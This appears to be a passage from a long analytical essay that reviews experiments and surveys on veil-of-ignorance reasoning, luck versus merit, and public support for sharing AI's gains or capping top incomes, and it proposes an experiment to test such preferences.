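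The experiment involved 167 students at the University of Mannheim. A giver had 12 units, worth €1 each, and could transfer any number of them to a receiver, who got only half of what the giver sent. Sending nothing left the giver with 12 and the receiver with 0, while sending 8 left each with 4. Some students knew they were the giver. Behind the veil, students chose the transfer before a random draw made them giver or receiver. In the private gamble, students made the same decision and faced the same draw, but nobody filled the other role or received its payout.

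| Average transfer (of 12 units) | Giver knows their role | Private gamble | Behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Men | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Women | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 |

On average, students transferred nearly as much when nobody else stood to gain as they did behind the veil, so caution can explain most of what they gave up. But of the 131 students who made both choices, 35% transferred more when a second person would receive the other payout, 21% transferred less and 44% the same amount. Those who transferred less may have disliked destroying money that somebody could have had.

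Men behaved almost identically in the two conditions, while 60% of the women transferred more behind the veil. But only 40 women were in the veil condition, and the published article's abstract mentions no difference between men and women.

Among the students, 4% chose equal payouts in the gamble and 14% chose them behind the veil. A person who cares only about the money at stake must be very cautious to want equal payouts in this gamble, with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 4. Fourteen students were not that cautious in the gamble but still chose equality once another person was involved. So a person can favour the highest floor, as Rawls does, without the extreme fear of risk that Harsanyi's reasoning seems to require, though few people favour it at all.

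By contrast, Frignani and Ponti (2012), in *Risk versus Social Preferences under the Veil of Ignorance*, estimated that risk aversion alone could account for choices behind the veil. Their model assumed that people trade off a higher average payout against a wider spread of payouts. The two experiments' disagreement about whether choices behind the veil really differ from choices in a gamble is unsurprising, since the average difference in Schildberg-Hörisch's data was only 0.4 units.

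### Choosing after the results are in

Bjerk (2016), in *In front of and behind the veil of ignorance*, made the other comparison. Students at the University of California, Los Angeles answered quiz questions for pay, at a rate per correct answer that varied randomly between them. Each student then proposed a fraction p of everyone's earnings to pool and split equally, so that a person would take home

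(1 − p) × own earnings + p × average earnings.

The experimenter drew one proposal at random and applied it to the whole group, which gave everyone a reason to propose what they actually wanted. Forty-three students proposed p before they knew the questions, their pay rate or their earnings. Another 43 proposed it after seeing everyone's earnings, with their own marked.

Students who did not know their earnings mostly proposed moderate sharing. The average proposal was 0.4, more than 85% wanted some sharing and fewer than 10% wanted complete sharing. When students knew their earnings, almost 70% proposed either no sharing or complete sharing. More than 70% of those with above-average earnings proposed no sharing, and almost 60% of those with below-average earnings proposed complete sharing. Most of the exceptions had earnings close to the average, so generosity cost them little. Another 35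 students who received random earnings without answering any questions were just as self-interested, so the high earners were not simply defending a reward for skill.

Bjerk concludes that most people support sharing as insurance before they know their own position. He finds a similar pattern in American survey data, where people's incomes vary less and their views harden as they get older. On a seven-point scale, 16% of people aged 60 to 65 took the strongest position against government action to reduce income differences, compared with 7% of those aged 20 to 25. The older group also took the strongest position in favour more often, at 22% compared with 17%.

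The experiment shows clearly that knowing their position changes what people ask for, but it is weaker evidence about their motive beforehand. No money was lost in sharing in Bjerk's design, so a student who expected average luck would have had the same average payout at any p, with less risk at a higher p. Anyone who was even slightly cautious and wanted only insurance should have proposed complete sharing, yet half of the proposals were 0.35 or lower. Perhaps these students expected to do better than average, or feared that others would stop trying. They may also have believed that people should keep much of what they earn, which is a view about fairness. Bjerk also asked what students would pay for a coin flip that might win them $100, and their answers did not predict how much sharing they proposed, even behind the veil.

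### Choosing a rule for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*. Most of them worked at DeepMind, Google's AI company. They ran five online studies with 2,508 participants and analysed data from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

Each participant harvested trees in one of four fields, some dense and some sparse, and earned more for a larger harvest. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should collect as many trees as possible, which meant working mainly in the dense fields, or collect trees for the players who started with the greatest disadvantage. Half chose before they learned which field was theirs. The three other players were computer programs, although in every study except the fourth the researchers told participants that these players were people.

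*How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), by two of the researchers, includes a chart in which almost 75% of the people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off. The accompanying text gives the share among people who knew their field as almost 25%, but also describes their bar as about half as tall, which would mean about 37%. The research article reports odds ratios. An odds ratio of 9 would raise a share from 25% to 75%, and one of 2.6 would raise it from 40% to 63%.

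| Study | People analysed | What was different | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off, veil against no veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | 776 | Larger repeat | 2.6 |
| 3 | 707 | Real-time game on screen | 2.2 |
| 4 | 213 | Participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 |
| 5 | 196 | Rules labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No reliable effect |

The effect was much smaller in the two large studies than in the first, which is common when researchers repeat a small experiment. It disappeared when the rules had neutral labels, although participants could still see charts of what each rule would do. So part of the effect depends on words such as "disadvantaged". The pattern did not appear in the last of the five versions, although Gabriel and McKee say it appeared in all of them.

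These results can be reconciled with those of Frohlich and Oppenheimer, where 1 group in 81 chose the highest floor. Weidinger and colleagues offered only two rules, so a participant who wanted a decent minimum and then a high average had to choose whichever came closer. The rules also covered only the help that the AI added, and people with dense fields kept everything they harvested themselves. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing rules that combine a guaranteed minimum with a high total.

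They think fairness, not caution, explains the choices behind the veil. In the first study, participants' answers about their willingness to take risks accounted for 6.5% of the variation in those choices, and their political views for 2.5% or less. Whether a participant mentioned fairness when explaining the choice accounted for 51.2% of the variation.

That comparison probably exaggerates the role of fairness. Participants explained their choices afterward, and someone who has just decided to help the disadvantaged will tend to call the decision fair. Answers to a general question about risk are also poor predictors of how a person handles a particular gamble, as Bjerk's coin flip suggests. Schildberg-Hörisch measured caution with the same payoffs that people faced behind the veil, and found that it mattered a great deal. One of Weidinger's participants, not knowing which field to expect,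 wrote that they "might as well make it more fair for everyone", which sounds like both fairness and self-protection.

The fourth study comes closest to a private gamble, because participants knew that no one else would gain or lose. People behind the veil were still more likely than people who knew their field to choose the rule that helped the worst-off, but they did not mention fairness reliably more often. The simplest explanation is that they were protecting themselves. The study had only 213 participants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

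Weidinger and Gabriel told Nautilus that the work was a proof of concept with a fairly small British sample. *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the “veil of ignorance”* (Dolan, 2023) quotes the researchers as hoping that others will test different uses of AI and different regions. Little follow-up research seems to have involved human participants, since *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* studies AI agents.

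### When the veil favours the greater total

*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with 6,261 people in which reasoning behind the veil shifted choices towards the largest total benefit. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Participants imagined an equal chance of being any of the six and said what they would want for themselves. Pushing would give them a 5 in 6 chance of living, compared with 1 in 6 otherwise. They then judged the ordinary version of the case and were more willing to approve of pushing than people who had not done the exercise.

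In another experiment, which used real money, participants behind the veil imagined a one in three chance of being an American whom a $200 donation would cure of blindness and a two in three chance of being an Indian whom it would help. They were then more likely to give the $200 to the Indian charity (Marketplace, 2020).

Huang and her colleagues also checked that arithmetic alone did not produce the effect. They used a case where a self-driving car must kill either its passenger or nine pedestrians. Some participants imagined having an equal chance of being each of the ten people, as impartiality requires, and so a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger. Others imagined a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger. Both groups had to think about odds and imagine being in other people's places, but the group with equal chances was more likely to approve of saving the nine.

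Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, take these findings as support for consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. The findings are also compatible with a preference for helping the worst-off, because the trolley and car cases hardly test it. Somebody dies whatever the decision, so the options differ only in how many people suffer the worst outcome. Someone who cared only about how bad that outcome is would have no reason to prefer either option, and everybody else would prefer the better odds. By contrast, the rules in the harvesting game differ in how much the worst-off player gets.

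The two rules can even agree. In a later experiment, Huang and other colleagues asked whether a hospital should give its last ventilator to a 65-year-old who arrived first or to a 25-year-old who arrived moments later. Either patient would live to 80 with the ventilator and die without it. Saving the younger patient adds 55 years of life instead of 15 and avoids the worst result, a life that ends at 25.

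The same person could therefore make the choices reported in both sets of findings. A person who follows Harsanyi wants the trolley to kill one instead of five, and may also want an AI assistant to help the poorest harvester, since an extra dollar is worth more to someone who has little. With AI's gains, a policy that cut the number of displaced people in the example society from 20 to 10 would resemble the trolley case. A policy that raised the income of all 20 at the owners' expense would resemble the harvest case. People who agree about the trolley can disagree about the second policy.

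### Do people keep their choice?

After the harvest, Weidinger and colleagues assigned each participant a new field at random and asked which rule they would choose for another round. The answers are most revealing for people whose first choice had helped them but would now cost them money. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off stood by that choice when they imagined having a dense field, compared with 30% of those who had made the same choice knowing their field. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and now faced a sparse field, about 30% stood by their choice, whether or not they had known their field the first time.

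Part of the gap arises because people who knew that their field was sparse could have chosen to help the worst-off purely out of self-interest, and would then switch for the same reason. People behind the veil had no such motive at the start, so fewer of them were choosing selfishly. The second choice was also hypothetical and came minutes after the first. The gap did not appear in the fourth and fifth studies.

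Stronger evidence comes from Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups, who still supported a floor after three rounds of paying for it. Bjerk's high earners rejected sharing, but they had never made a choice behind the veil. He put each student in only one of the two situations because a choice made in ignorance might influence a later one. The order may explain the difference, since people who commit early seem more willing to pay than people who are first asked when they already know they have won.

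Talking also makes some people more willing to share. Bjerk let 40 other students chat anonymously for five minutes after they had seen their earnings. Proposals for no sharing fell from almost 35% of the total to about 15%, and proposals to split half of all earnings rose from about 5% to over 25%. Just over 30% of proposals were still for complete sharing, so the low earners had not compromised. Bjerk did not save the messages, so we don't know which arguments worked.

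Reasoning behind a veil can change the minds even of people who know which side they are on. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, found that older participants opposed giving a ventilator to a younger patient over an older one, but older participants who first imagined an even chance of being either patient favoured it. All of them knew their own age, but they were judging a doctor's decision about strangers and had nothing to lose by being impartial. An owner asked to support a tax on their own AI profits would have much more to lose.

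### Equal chances or equal outcomes

A fair-minded person may still not want a more equal income distribution, because people disagree about what fairness requires when outcomes are uncertain. In *Justice under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2013) removed self-protection as a motive by having spectators with no stake in the result divide money between other people. They avoided a veil of ignorance because it would have given participants a reason to insure themselves.

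Two recipients earned a sum together by doing the same amount of work, and a spectator split it between them. One recipient always received exactly what the spectator allocated. The other usually received more or less than their allocation, depending on luck, but the same amount on average. Almost every spectator split the money equally when neither recipient faced risk. When one did, spectators' decisions varied widely, and they tended to allocate less to that recipient as the risk grew.

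A simple case shows how fair-minded spectators can disagree. Suppose they are dividing 100 between two recipients, and the risky recipient's share will either double or vanish with equal probability. Both recipients have a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 0.5.

| What the spectator wants | Risky recipient | Safe recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average payouts | 50 | 50 |
| Equal expected utility | 67 | 33 |
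| Highest total utility | 33 | 67 |
| Smallest average gap between final payouts | 33 | 67 |

Someone who wants equal expected utility compensates the risky recipient for bearing the risk, while someone who wants the highest total utility gives that recipient less, because the money might be lost. The last row has the same numbers for a different reason. If the risky share doubles, both recipients end up with 67. Cettolin and Riedl found that most spectators' decisions fitted some form of equality before the outcome was known, but many fitted the wish for equal final payouts or for the highest total utility.

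This disagreement matters for the example society because the veil already gives everyone equal chances. Someone who thinks equal chances are enough would consider No sharing fair, even though its incomes range from 20 to 400, and would want a floor only as insurance. Someone who cares about final incomes would want a floor even if they were certain never to need it. Outside the thought experiment, a translator and a plumber face different risks from AI, so even someone who cares only about equal chances has a reason to compensate the translator.

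## Do people choose differently when the gains come from AI?

Harsanyi's and Rawls's rules don't depend on where an income comes from. Each selects the same row of the example society's table whether the owners' 400 comes from AI, oil or a lottery. But people are much more willing to redistribute money won by luck than money earned by doing better work, so how they would divide AI's gains may depend on whether they see those gains as luck or as earned.

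### Luck and performance

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, paired online workers who had completed the same task, and provisionally gave one member of each pair $6 and the other nothing. A thousand spectators in the United States and a thousand in Norway could then each move money between the two workers in one pair, who received the resulting amounts. In some pairs a lottery had picked the winner, and in others the winner had done the task better. In a third version a lottery picked the winner, but the loser received only $1 for every $2 the spectator took from the winner. The table shows the share of spectators who left both workers with equal amounts.

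| How one worker came to have the $6 | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Lottery, with half of any transfer lost | 58.1% | 76.0% |
| Better performance | 15.3% | 35.6% |

Spectators' choices depended heavily on whether luck or performance had caused the gap, and very little on the cost of sharing. When luck had caused it, most spectators in both countries left the workers with $2 each, even though this destroyed a third of the money. The Floor rule has a similar cost, about 1.8 for every 1 that reaches the displaced people. The Highest floor costs owners and workers together 4.75 for every 1 that the displaced people gain, compared with No sharing. The experiment did not test a cost that high. Spectators also had nothing of their own at stake, which makes waste easier to accept.

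Almås and colleagues use the choices to estimate how common three views of fairness are. The people they call libertarians let a lucky winner keep everything, and make up 29.4% of Americans and 13.8% of Norwegians. Egalitarians split the money equally even when one worker did better, and make up 15.3% of Americans and 35.6% of Norwegians. Meritocrats, the largest group in both countries at 37.5% and 42.5%, accept inequality caused by performance but not by luck. These choices don't fit utilitarian spectators, who would have no reason to treat a lottery winner and a better worker differently.

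The team then ran a similar experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. *Fairness Across the World*, published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in September 2026, again finds that the source of a gap matters much more than the cost of closing it. Countries disagree mostly about whether luck is a fair reason for a gap. Most people in China and India opposed redistributing what someone had gained by chance, according to *Luck or merit?*, AlphaGalileo's press release on the study. An argument that AI fortunes are mostly luck would therefore persuade more people in Norway than in India.

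### Which of the two AI income resembles

In the experiment, a single cause, either the lottery or the task, decided both who gained and who lost. With AI, gains and losses can have different causes. A translator who loses her customers to a chatbot was not competing with the AI firm's founder at the same task. Her loss looks like bad luck, while the founder can attribute the gain to years of work. A meritocrat could want the translator compensated without thinking the founder's fortune unfair. A floor fits that view better than equal shares do, because it compensates for the loss and otherwise leaves the gap alone.

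Owners also get their shares in different ways. One of the ten in the example society might have built the system, another joined the firm early, and a third inherited the shares. The clearest case of performance is probably when two workers have the same AI tool and one uses it better.

Most people will not know how much of an AI fortune came from luck. Suppose a meritocratic spectator dividing $6 between a winner and a loser would give the winner all of it for better work but $3 for luck, and thinks the two equally likely. Giving $6 or $3 has an even chance of being exactly right, while giving $4.50 is certain to be wrong, but only by $1.50. In *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour* (2021), Cappelen, Mollerstrom and colleagues found that such uncertainty moved most meritocrats strongly towards equal shares. If the same happens with AI, doubt about whether the owners earned their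 money would by itself increase support for sharing it.

*Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence consistent with a self-serving bias in people's beliefs about what causes inequality. The founder of an AI company will therefore probably be more convinced that the gains from AI are deserved than a translator who loses work to it.

### Experiments in which AI causes the gap

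The most direct test so far is *AI-driven income inequality and preferences for redistribution* (Vesely and Amaris, 2025), which asked 750 participants to choose their preferred income distribution in scenarios where AI either could or could not account for the initial income differences. Participants chose more equal distributions when AI was the cause. Vesely and Amaris registered their analysis in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely, but they call the shift "not dramatic" and think it does not by itself justify rebuilding redistributive policy. Participants only stated their preferences. The study also varied the cause of the income gap but not what participants knew about their own position, so it can't show whether the shift would occur among people who didn't know their position.

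*The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies in which 4,956 participants consistently paid workers less when the workers had used AI. This happened in imagined cases and with real payments to gig workers, and it depended partly on how much effort participants thought the worker had made. People seem to regard pay as less fully earned when the work was done with AI, which agrees with the result of Vesely and Amaris.

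The feeling that AI income is unearned could increase inequality by shifting money from workers to owners, unless people apply it to profits as well as pay. When a client pays a worker less for using AI, the client keeps the difference. If employers do the same, workers who adopt AI will earn less than their output would justify, and the firm will keep the difference.

In *Inequality Aversion in AI-Assisted Routine and Creative Work*, Campigotto, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to test whether people treat skilled use of AI as merit. Some workers count the zeros in a grid, and others write a very short children's story. In each task, some workers can consult a chatbot and others can't. The better performer in each pair provisionally gets €6 and the other gets nothing. British spectators learn who did better and, where a chatbot was available, who relied on it more,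 and then decide whether to redistribute the money.

Campigotto and colleagues predict that the chatbot will not change the splits in the counting task, because spectators may see it as a tool that some people use better. They predict more equal splits for stories, because using AI may look like cheating, and even more equal splits when an AI also grades the stories. Their 2025 presentation contains these predictions but no results. Even with results, we would learn about the 70 workers in the example society but little about the owners, because both people in each pair are workers.

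### What people say when they know their position

Outside the laboratory, people judge policies with their own jobs in mind. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses surveys and experiments from Western Europe to study workers in occupations highly exposed to AI, meaning that AI can do or assist with much of their work. These workers support redistribution less than others do and lean towards the mainstream right. The paper's explanation is that they tend to expect AI to raise their pay and improve their job prospects, unlike workers facing earlier kinds of automation.

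A worker can't tell from her exposure to AI whether she will gain or lose. In Jackson and Kanik's model, both the engineers who build AI and the workers it replaces are highly exposed, but their pay moves in opposite directions. An exposed worker who opposes an income floor because she expects to gain is therefore guessing, and if she is wrong, she will have opposed a floor that would have protected her.

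Support for sharing AI's gains is much higher in American polls. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a survey, conducted from 18 to 29 June, of 1,690 adults. In it, 69% supported Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund, including 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans.

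Verasight randomly chose whether respondents saw Sanders's name. Among those who did, support was 48% for Republicans and 64% overall, 5 points lower than among those who didn't. According to Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan*, the share who *strongly* supported the plan was 3 points higher with his name. The 5-point difference in overall support could be chance. The margin of error is 2.8 points for the whole sample, so if half of the respondents saw each version, it is about 4 points for each half and between 5 and 6 for the difference.

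The question, as Gizmodo quotes it, describes the transfer without mentioning possible effects on investment or on pension funds that own the shares. It also leaves out how the public fund would spend its money. Some respondents may have wanted control over the companies rather than money. In the same survey, 43% thought that AI companies propose regulations mainly to benefit themselves, while 9% thought the companies were really trying to protect the public, and 81% wanted the government to be able to block a risky AI system. Someone who distrusts the companies has a reason to want the public to own half of them even if the shares never pay a dividend.

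### Seventy-nine policies and one sponsor

A much larger survey, *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), comes from CSAIP, an American group that develops policies to spread AI's gains, and its polling partner Blue Rose Research. It covers 79 policies, from wage insurance to a national wealth fund. Respondents read a very short argument for and against a policy, then chose to support or oppose it, with no undecided option. A majority supported 61 of the 79 policies, and each of the dozen most popular had at least 70% support.

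Policies on jobs and training did clearly better than those on taxes, income support or ownership. This agrees with Parr's prediction that people insuring themselves against automation would want retraining and new jobs as well as cash. CSAIP cautions that its results may also reflect people being less familiar with taxes on AI and public ownership.

AI does not seem to have made these policies popular. Majorities supported 61 of the 79 policies, including 31 of the 48 that mention AI, which leaves 30 of the 31 that do not. Mentioning AI did not necessarily put people off, because the policies that do not mention it, which CSAIP included as a baseline, were different proposals. A proper test would describe the same policy to two random halves of the sample, to one as a response to AI and to the other as a response to something else.

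CSAIP says it wants AI's gains to reach all Americans, and its own heading calls the policies "progressive". It also chose which policies to test, so its "61 of 79" result partly reflects that choice. However, it tested every policy against an opposing argument, which Verasight did not do, and it warns that a popular policy may be ineffective.

An earlier Blue Rose survey had already drawn criticism. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a think tank that sees productivity growth as the remedy for high living costs, objects to a question that made respondents choose between helping workers at the expense of tech companies' profits and letting the companies profit while jobs disappeared. Respondents could not answer that growth might help both. The survey ended with an advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, and measured how far it moved voters towards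 Democrats. ITIF is not neutral, but its objection to the question is right. The answers show which of two outcomes people prefer when the wording assumes that sharing must reduce profits and that profits must eliminate jobs.

In another Blue Rose survey, 12,000 Americans imagined a world in which AI and robots did almost all paid work. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that the most common answer to who should own the machines was every citizen, in equal shares. Most respondents also preferred a government job guarantee to a basic income. The scenario works a little like a veil of ignorance, because a translator and a plumber who have both lost their jobs no longer have different occupations to protect. That may help explain why answers varied little by age and only somewhat by party. The veil is incomplete, though, because people with large shareholdings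 still knew they had them.

### Why a poll is not a choice behind the veil

Suppose the example society takes half of each owner's income and divides it equally among all 100 people. If no money is lost in the transfer, owners end up with 220, workers with 100 and displaced people with 40. Ninety people gain, so the plan would pass with 90% of the vote even if everyone voted selfishly. Someone with logarithmic utility who did not know their place would also want the plan, because its certainty equivalent is 90, compared with 71 under No sharing.

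Suppose only a tenth of the money arrives, because the owners invest less or move abroad. Everyone receives 2 instead of 20, and the owners end up with 202 each. The same 90 people still gain, so they would still vote for the plan if they thought only of their own income. But the plan's certainty equivalent is now 69, so the person behind the veil would turn it down. That person has a 10% chance of being an owner and losing nearly 200, a loss that a voter who knows she is not an owner can ignore.

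A poll majority for taking from a small group is therefore weak evidence of what people would choose without knowing their position, however large the sample. Many supporters are probably thinking of fairness, but the poll can't separate them from people who support the policy because they expect to receive the money. The bias can also run the other way, as it seems to among the exposed workers in Western Europe. Respondents also judge each policy by itself and can approve every one without giving anything up, while a society choosing a rule has to make trade-offs.

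### An experiment that would test it

No published study appears to have asked people to choose a rule for dividing AI's gains before they knew whether they would gain or lose. Gabriel suggested in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that people who didn't know their wealth or social standing might oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose by it. The closest thing to a test is the harvesting game that he and Weidinger later used, but its participants chose whom an AI assistant should help, and none of them owned the AI or lost their livelihood to it.

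The missing experiment could use the example society. Groups of 100 people would do a paid task, such as transcribing recordings, and then learn that software will soon do it. In the next round, 20 would lose most of their pay, 70 would earn more by using the software and 10 would receive the income from owning it. Before a draw assigned these positions, each person would set a floor on a scale that showed what every position would receive and how much the average would fall. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students never saw this effect on the average. The researchers would then apply one randomly chosen proposal to the whole group.

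Other groups would face the same payments, but the payments would come from either a lottery or a contest that the best performers win. In the contest, people who think they are good at the task would guess their place. *Justice in the Shadow of Self-Interest* avoided this problem. Participants said how they would divide 105 Polish zloty among three people who had decoded one, two and four sheets of text. They then opened an envelope that showed how many sheets they would decode themselves, a number they could not have predicted from their own ability.

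An experiment would need four groups of participants for each cause: people behind the veil, people who already know their place, spectators, and people who face the same payments as a private gamble. Comparing the floors the groups set would distinguish several explanations.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Behind the veil, the same floor whatever the cause | People look only at incomes, as Harsanyi and Rawls assumed |
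| The same floor for AI as for the lottery, and a lower one for the contest | People treat AI's gains as luck |
| A higher floor for AI than for the lottery or the contest | Something about AI itself matters, such as distrust of AI firms |
| The same floor in the private gamble as behind the veil | People are protecting themselves |

The researchers would need about 390 people in each of the 12 conditions, or about 4,700 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of people who want a floor of at least 50. That is less than a tenth of CSAIP's sample. They should run the study in at least one country where most people accept luck as a fair source of income. After the draw, participants should choose again, to show whether new owners still support the floor they asked for.

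The main weakness of such a study would be its low stakes. Researchers could offer participants in a poorer country a month's wages, but they can't take away anyone's occupation for life. They could make a bad draw last longer by running the study over several months, with displaced participants earning less in every session.

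## Would people also choose a cap at the top?

Under the Floor rule, the ten owners in the example society keep 290 each, and some people will think that is too much regardless of what the poorest receive. If the society kept the floor of 50 and also capped incomes at 200, the displaced people would still have 50 and the workers 80, but average income would fall from 95 to 86. Someone choosing behind the veil would lose in 10 of the 100 places and gain in none. With logarithmic utility, the certainty equivalent drops from 83 to 80. More cautious people lose less, because they give less weight to the best places. Even someone who cares only about the lowest income has no reason to want the cap, since that income is 50 either way.

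The answer changes if the money goes to other people. If the 900 that the owners give up were split equally among the other 90 people, each would have 10 more and the certainty equivalent would rise to 90. A chooser with logarithmic utility would accept the cap if about 30% of the money reached those 90 people.

But a cap is a poor way to raise money. It works like a 100% tax on income above 200, which leaves owners little reason to earn more than that. Suppose each owner's income above 200 falls in proportion to the tax rate, from 90 with no tax to zero at 100%. A 50% tax then collects 22.5 from each owner, while the cap collects nothing. So a chooser who wants to redistribute the owners' money should choose a high tax rate below 100% instead.

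### Reasons to cap incomes even if nobody gets the money

Owners of large fortunes might use them to gain political power and repeal the floor. Suppose repeal would return the society to No sharing, and the cap would prevent it. Someone with logarithmic utility would then choose the cap if the owners would otherwise have at least a 25% chance of succeeding. Someone with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 would choose it if the chance were at least 3%. Self-interest alone therefore gives people a reason to want a cap, and a strong one if they are cautious.

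A cap would protect the floor only if it took effect before the fortunes grew, because people rich enough to repeal a floor could try to repeal a cap as well. Limits on political donations would address this influence more directly and reduce output less, though rich people can also gain influence through newspapers, lobbying or threats to move abroad.

People may also care about their income relative to other people's. If a 10% rise in average income bothers them as much as losing 4% of their own, the capped version of the example society is a better choice for them than the Floor rule. Harsanyi and Rawls would both reject this reason for a cap if it rests on envy, because Harsanyi thought a moral theory should ignore envious preferences and Rawls assumed that people behind the veil have none. They would have weaker grounds for rejecting it if the owners' spending harms other people, for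 example by raising the price of housing.

Third, money adds less to a life the more of it someone has. With logarithmic utility, falling from 290 to 200 matters as much to an owner as falling from 80 to 55 matters to a worker, which seems to overstate the owner's loss. If income above 200 added nothing at all to a life, the chooser would lose nothing from a cap there, but she would gain nothing from it either. If the extra money does the owners no good, that is a reason to give it to someone else, but it is a reason for a cap only if the cap achieves something besides taking the money away.

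### Limitarianism

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns has made the best-known case for upper limits. Robeyns (2018), in *Where do people put the riches-line?*, describes limitarianism as the view that there should be caps on how much of a valuable resource people can have or use. The riches line is the point above which a person has too much. She argues for limiting wealth mainly because great fortunes undermine political equality and because money the rich hardly need could meet others' urgent needs. Limitarians have since applied the idea to other goods, such as each person's greenhouse gas emissions, with a separate threshold for each purpose.

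Critics say a cap leaves too much undecided. In the example society, a cap of 200 rules out No sharing and the Floor row, but it doesn't settle the choice between the Highest floor and Equal shares. They also call limitarianism redundant, because other principles already take money from the rich. The Highest floor, for example, leaves owners with 125 even without a cap. The needs argument is vulnerable to this objection, since a tax that pays for a floor also meets people's needs. The argument from power is less vulnerable, because it gives a reason to limit fortunes even when everyone at the bottom is secure.

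A limitarian's answer to the objection about incentives depends on the same difference. If the aim is to meet needs, the right tax rate is the one that raises the most money, which is probably below 100%, but protecting democracy may justify losing some output. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that a tax would have changed what Bill Gates did, which helps limitarians somewhat, but they imagined the government taking half of his largest returns, and a cap takes all of them.

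Philosophers call it levelling down when a change makes some people worse off and nobody better off, as the cap does in the example society. A limitarian can reply that the other 90 people do gain a more equal say in politics, which a table of incomes does not show. But this reply answers the objection only if there is evidence that the cap protects their influence.

### Groups in the laboratory rarely limited the top

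Only 7 of the 81 groups that agreed on a rule in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment chose to limit the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. Most groups preferred the floor rule, which had the highest top income of the four rules in the first practice round.

A limit on the income gap was the closest option to a cap that Frohlich and Oppenheimer offered, but a society could meet it by raising the lowest incomes. The experiment did not include extreme wealth, so it can't show whether the students would have limited incomes of hundreds of millions of dollars.

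Fair Limits, a research team that includes Robeyns, invited the public to take part in a veil of ignorance thought experiment. In *A philosophical experiment about inequality*, Robeyns and Meijers (2018) present this as a way to involve real people, in place of the usual debates and opinion pieces. The group experiments remain the better evidence about choices behind a veil, because their participants were paid according to the rule they chose.

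### Support for caps in surveys

Most people who know they are not at the top favour a cap. The largest test, *Preferences for income and wealth limits* (Ferreira, Ramoglou and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 3,954 people in the United States and Germany. In the basic version, Americans said whether the government should limit the pay of chief executives at the 500 largest US companies. The researchers varied the executives' typical pay from $500,000 to $500 million and the employees' from $25,000 to $500,000.

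Participants were also told that each shareholder would receive at most $1, and that employees' conditions and tax revenue would not change. Supporting a cap on these terms is close to supporting levelling down, because almost nobody would get the money. Yet 83% of participants, including 62% of the Republicans, favoured a limit in at least one scenario. Support rose to 90% when companies would set a common limit themselves, and fell to 72% when the question was about entrepreneurs' wealth.

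Another group read that a limit would harm the performance of the executives and their companies. Overall support did not change significantly, perhaps because the warning included no figure for the harm.

The 83% figure overstates how many people would want a cap in addition to a decent floor. Most of these supporters, 54% of the sample, stopped supporting a limit as employees' pay rose. Ferreira and colleagues classify them as "weak" limitarians, who mainly dislike the gap within the company. Another 28% were "strong" limitarians, who still supported a limit when employees earned $500,000.

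That figure depends heavily on the definition. It falls to 17% if it counts only people who wanted a cap when executives and employees earned exactly the same, and rises to 70% if it includes everyone who wanted one at some level of executive pay while employees earned $500,000. When asked directly, 39% said they favoured a limit even if workers were paid well enough. A substantial minority seems to want a cap for its own sake, and many others would probably be content with better pay at the bottom.

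Strong limitarians worried more than others about corruption and environmental damage caused by concentrated wealth, and thought less of executives' merit. This fits the argument from power, although a correlation can't show that these worries caused their support for a limit. Strong limitarians were also the most willing to spend an extra minute signing a real petition for a limit. In the basic version, 59% of them signed, compared with 48% of weak limitarians.

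### Where people put the line

Robeyns noticed that people's opinion of limitarianism depended partly on where the limit would be. When Ferreira and colleagues asked people what limits they would set, if any, 77% set one on executives' pay, with a median of $15 million a year, and 68% set one on entrepreneurs' wealth, with a median of $5 billion. Both medians would be higher if they included the people who wanted no limit.

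If an income of 50 in the example society means $50,000, then $15 million is about 50 times what an owner receives under the Floor rule. A cap at that level would not affect any of the owners, but it would affect the founders of leading AI companies, since someone who owns 1% of a company worth $1 trillion has twice the median limit on wealth. Popular support for caps therefore applies to a few enormous fortunes and is little evidence that people would limit ordinary high incomes.

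Hardly any of these respondents can have expected to run one of the 500 largest companies, so they could ignore the loss to those at the top, as could the people polled about AI policy. No experiment seems to have offered people a cap this high before they learned their own position.

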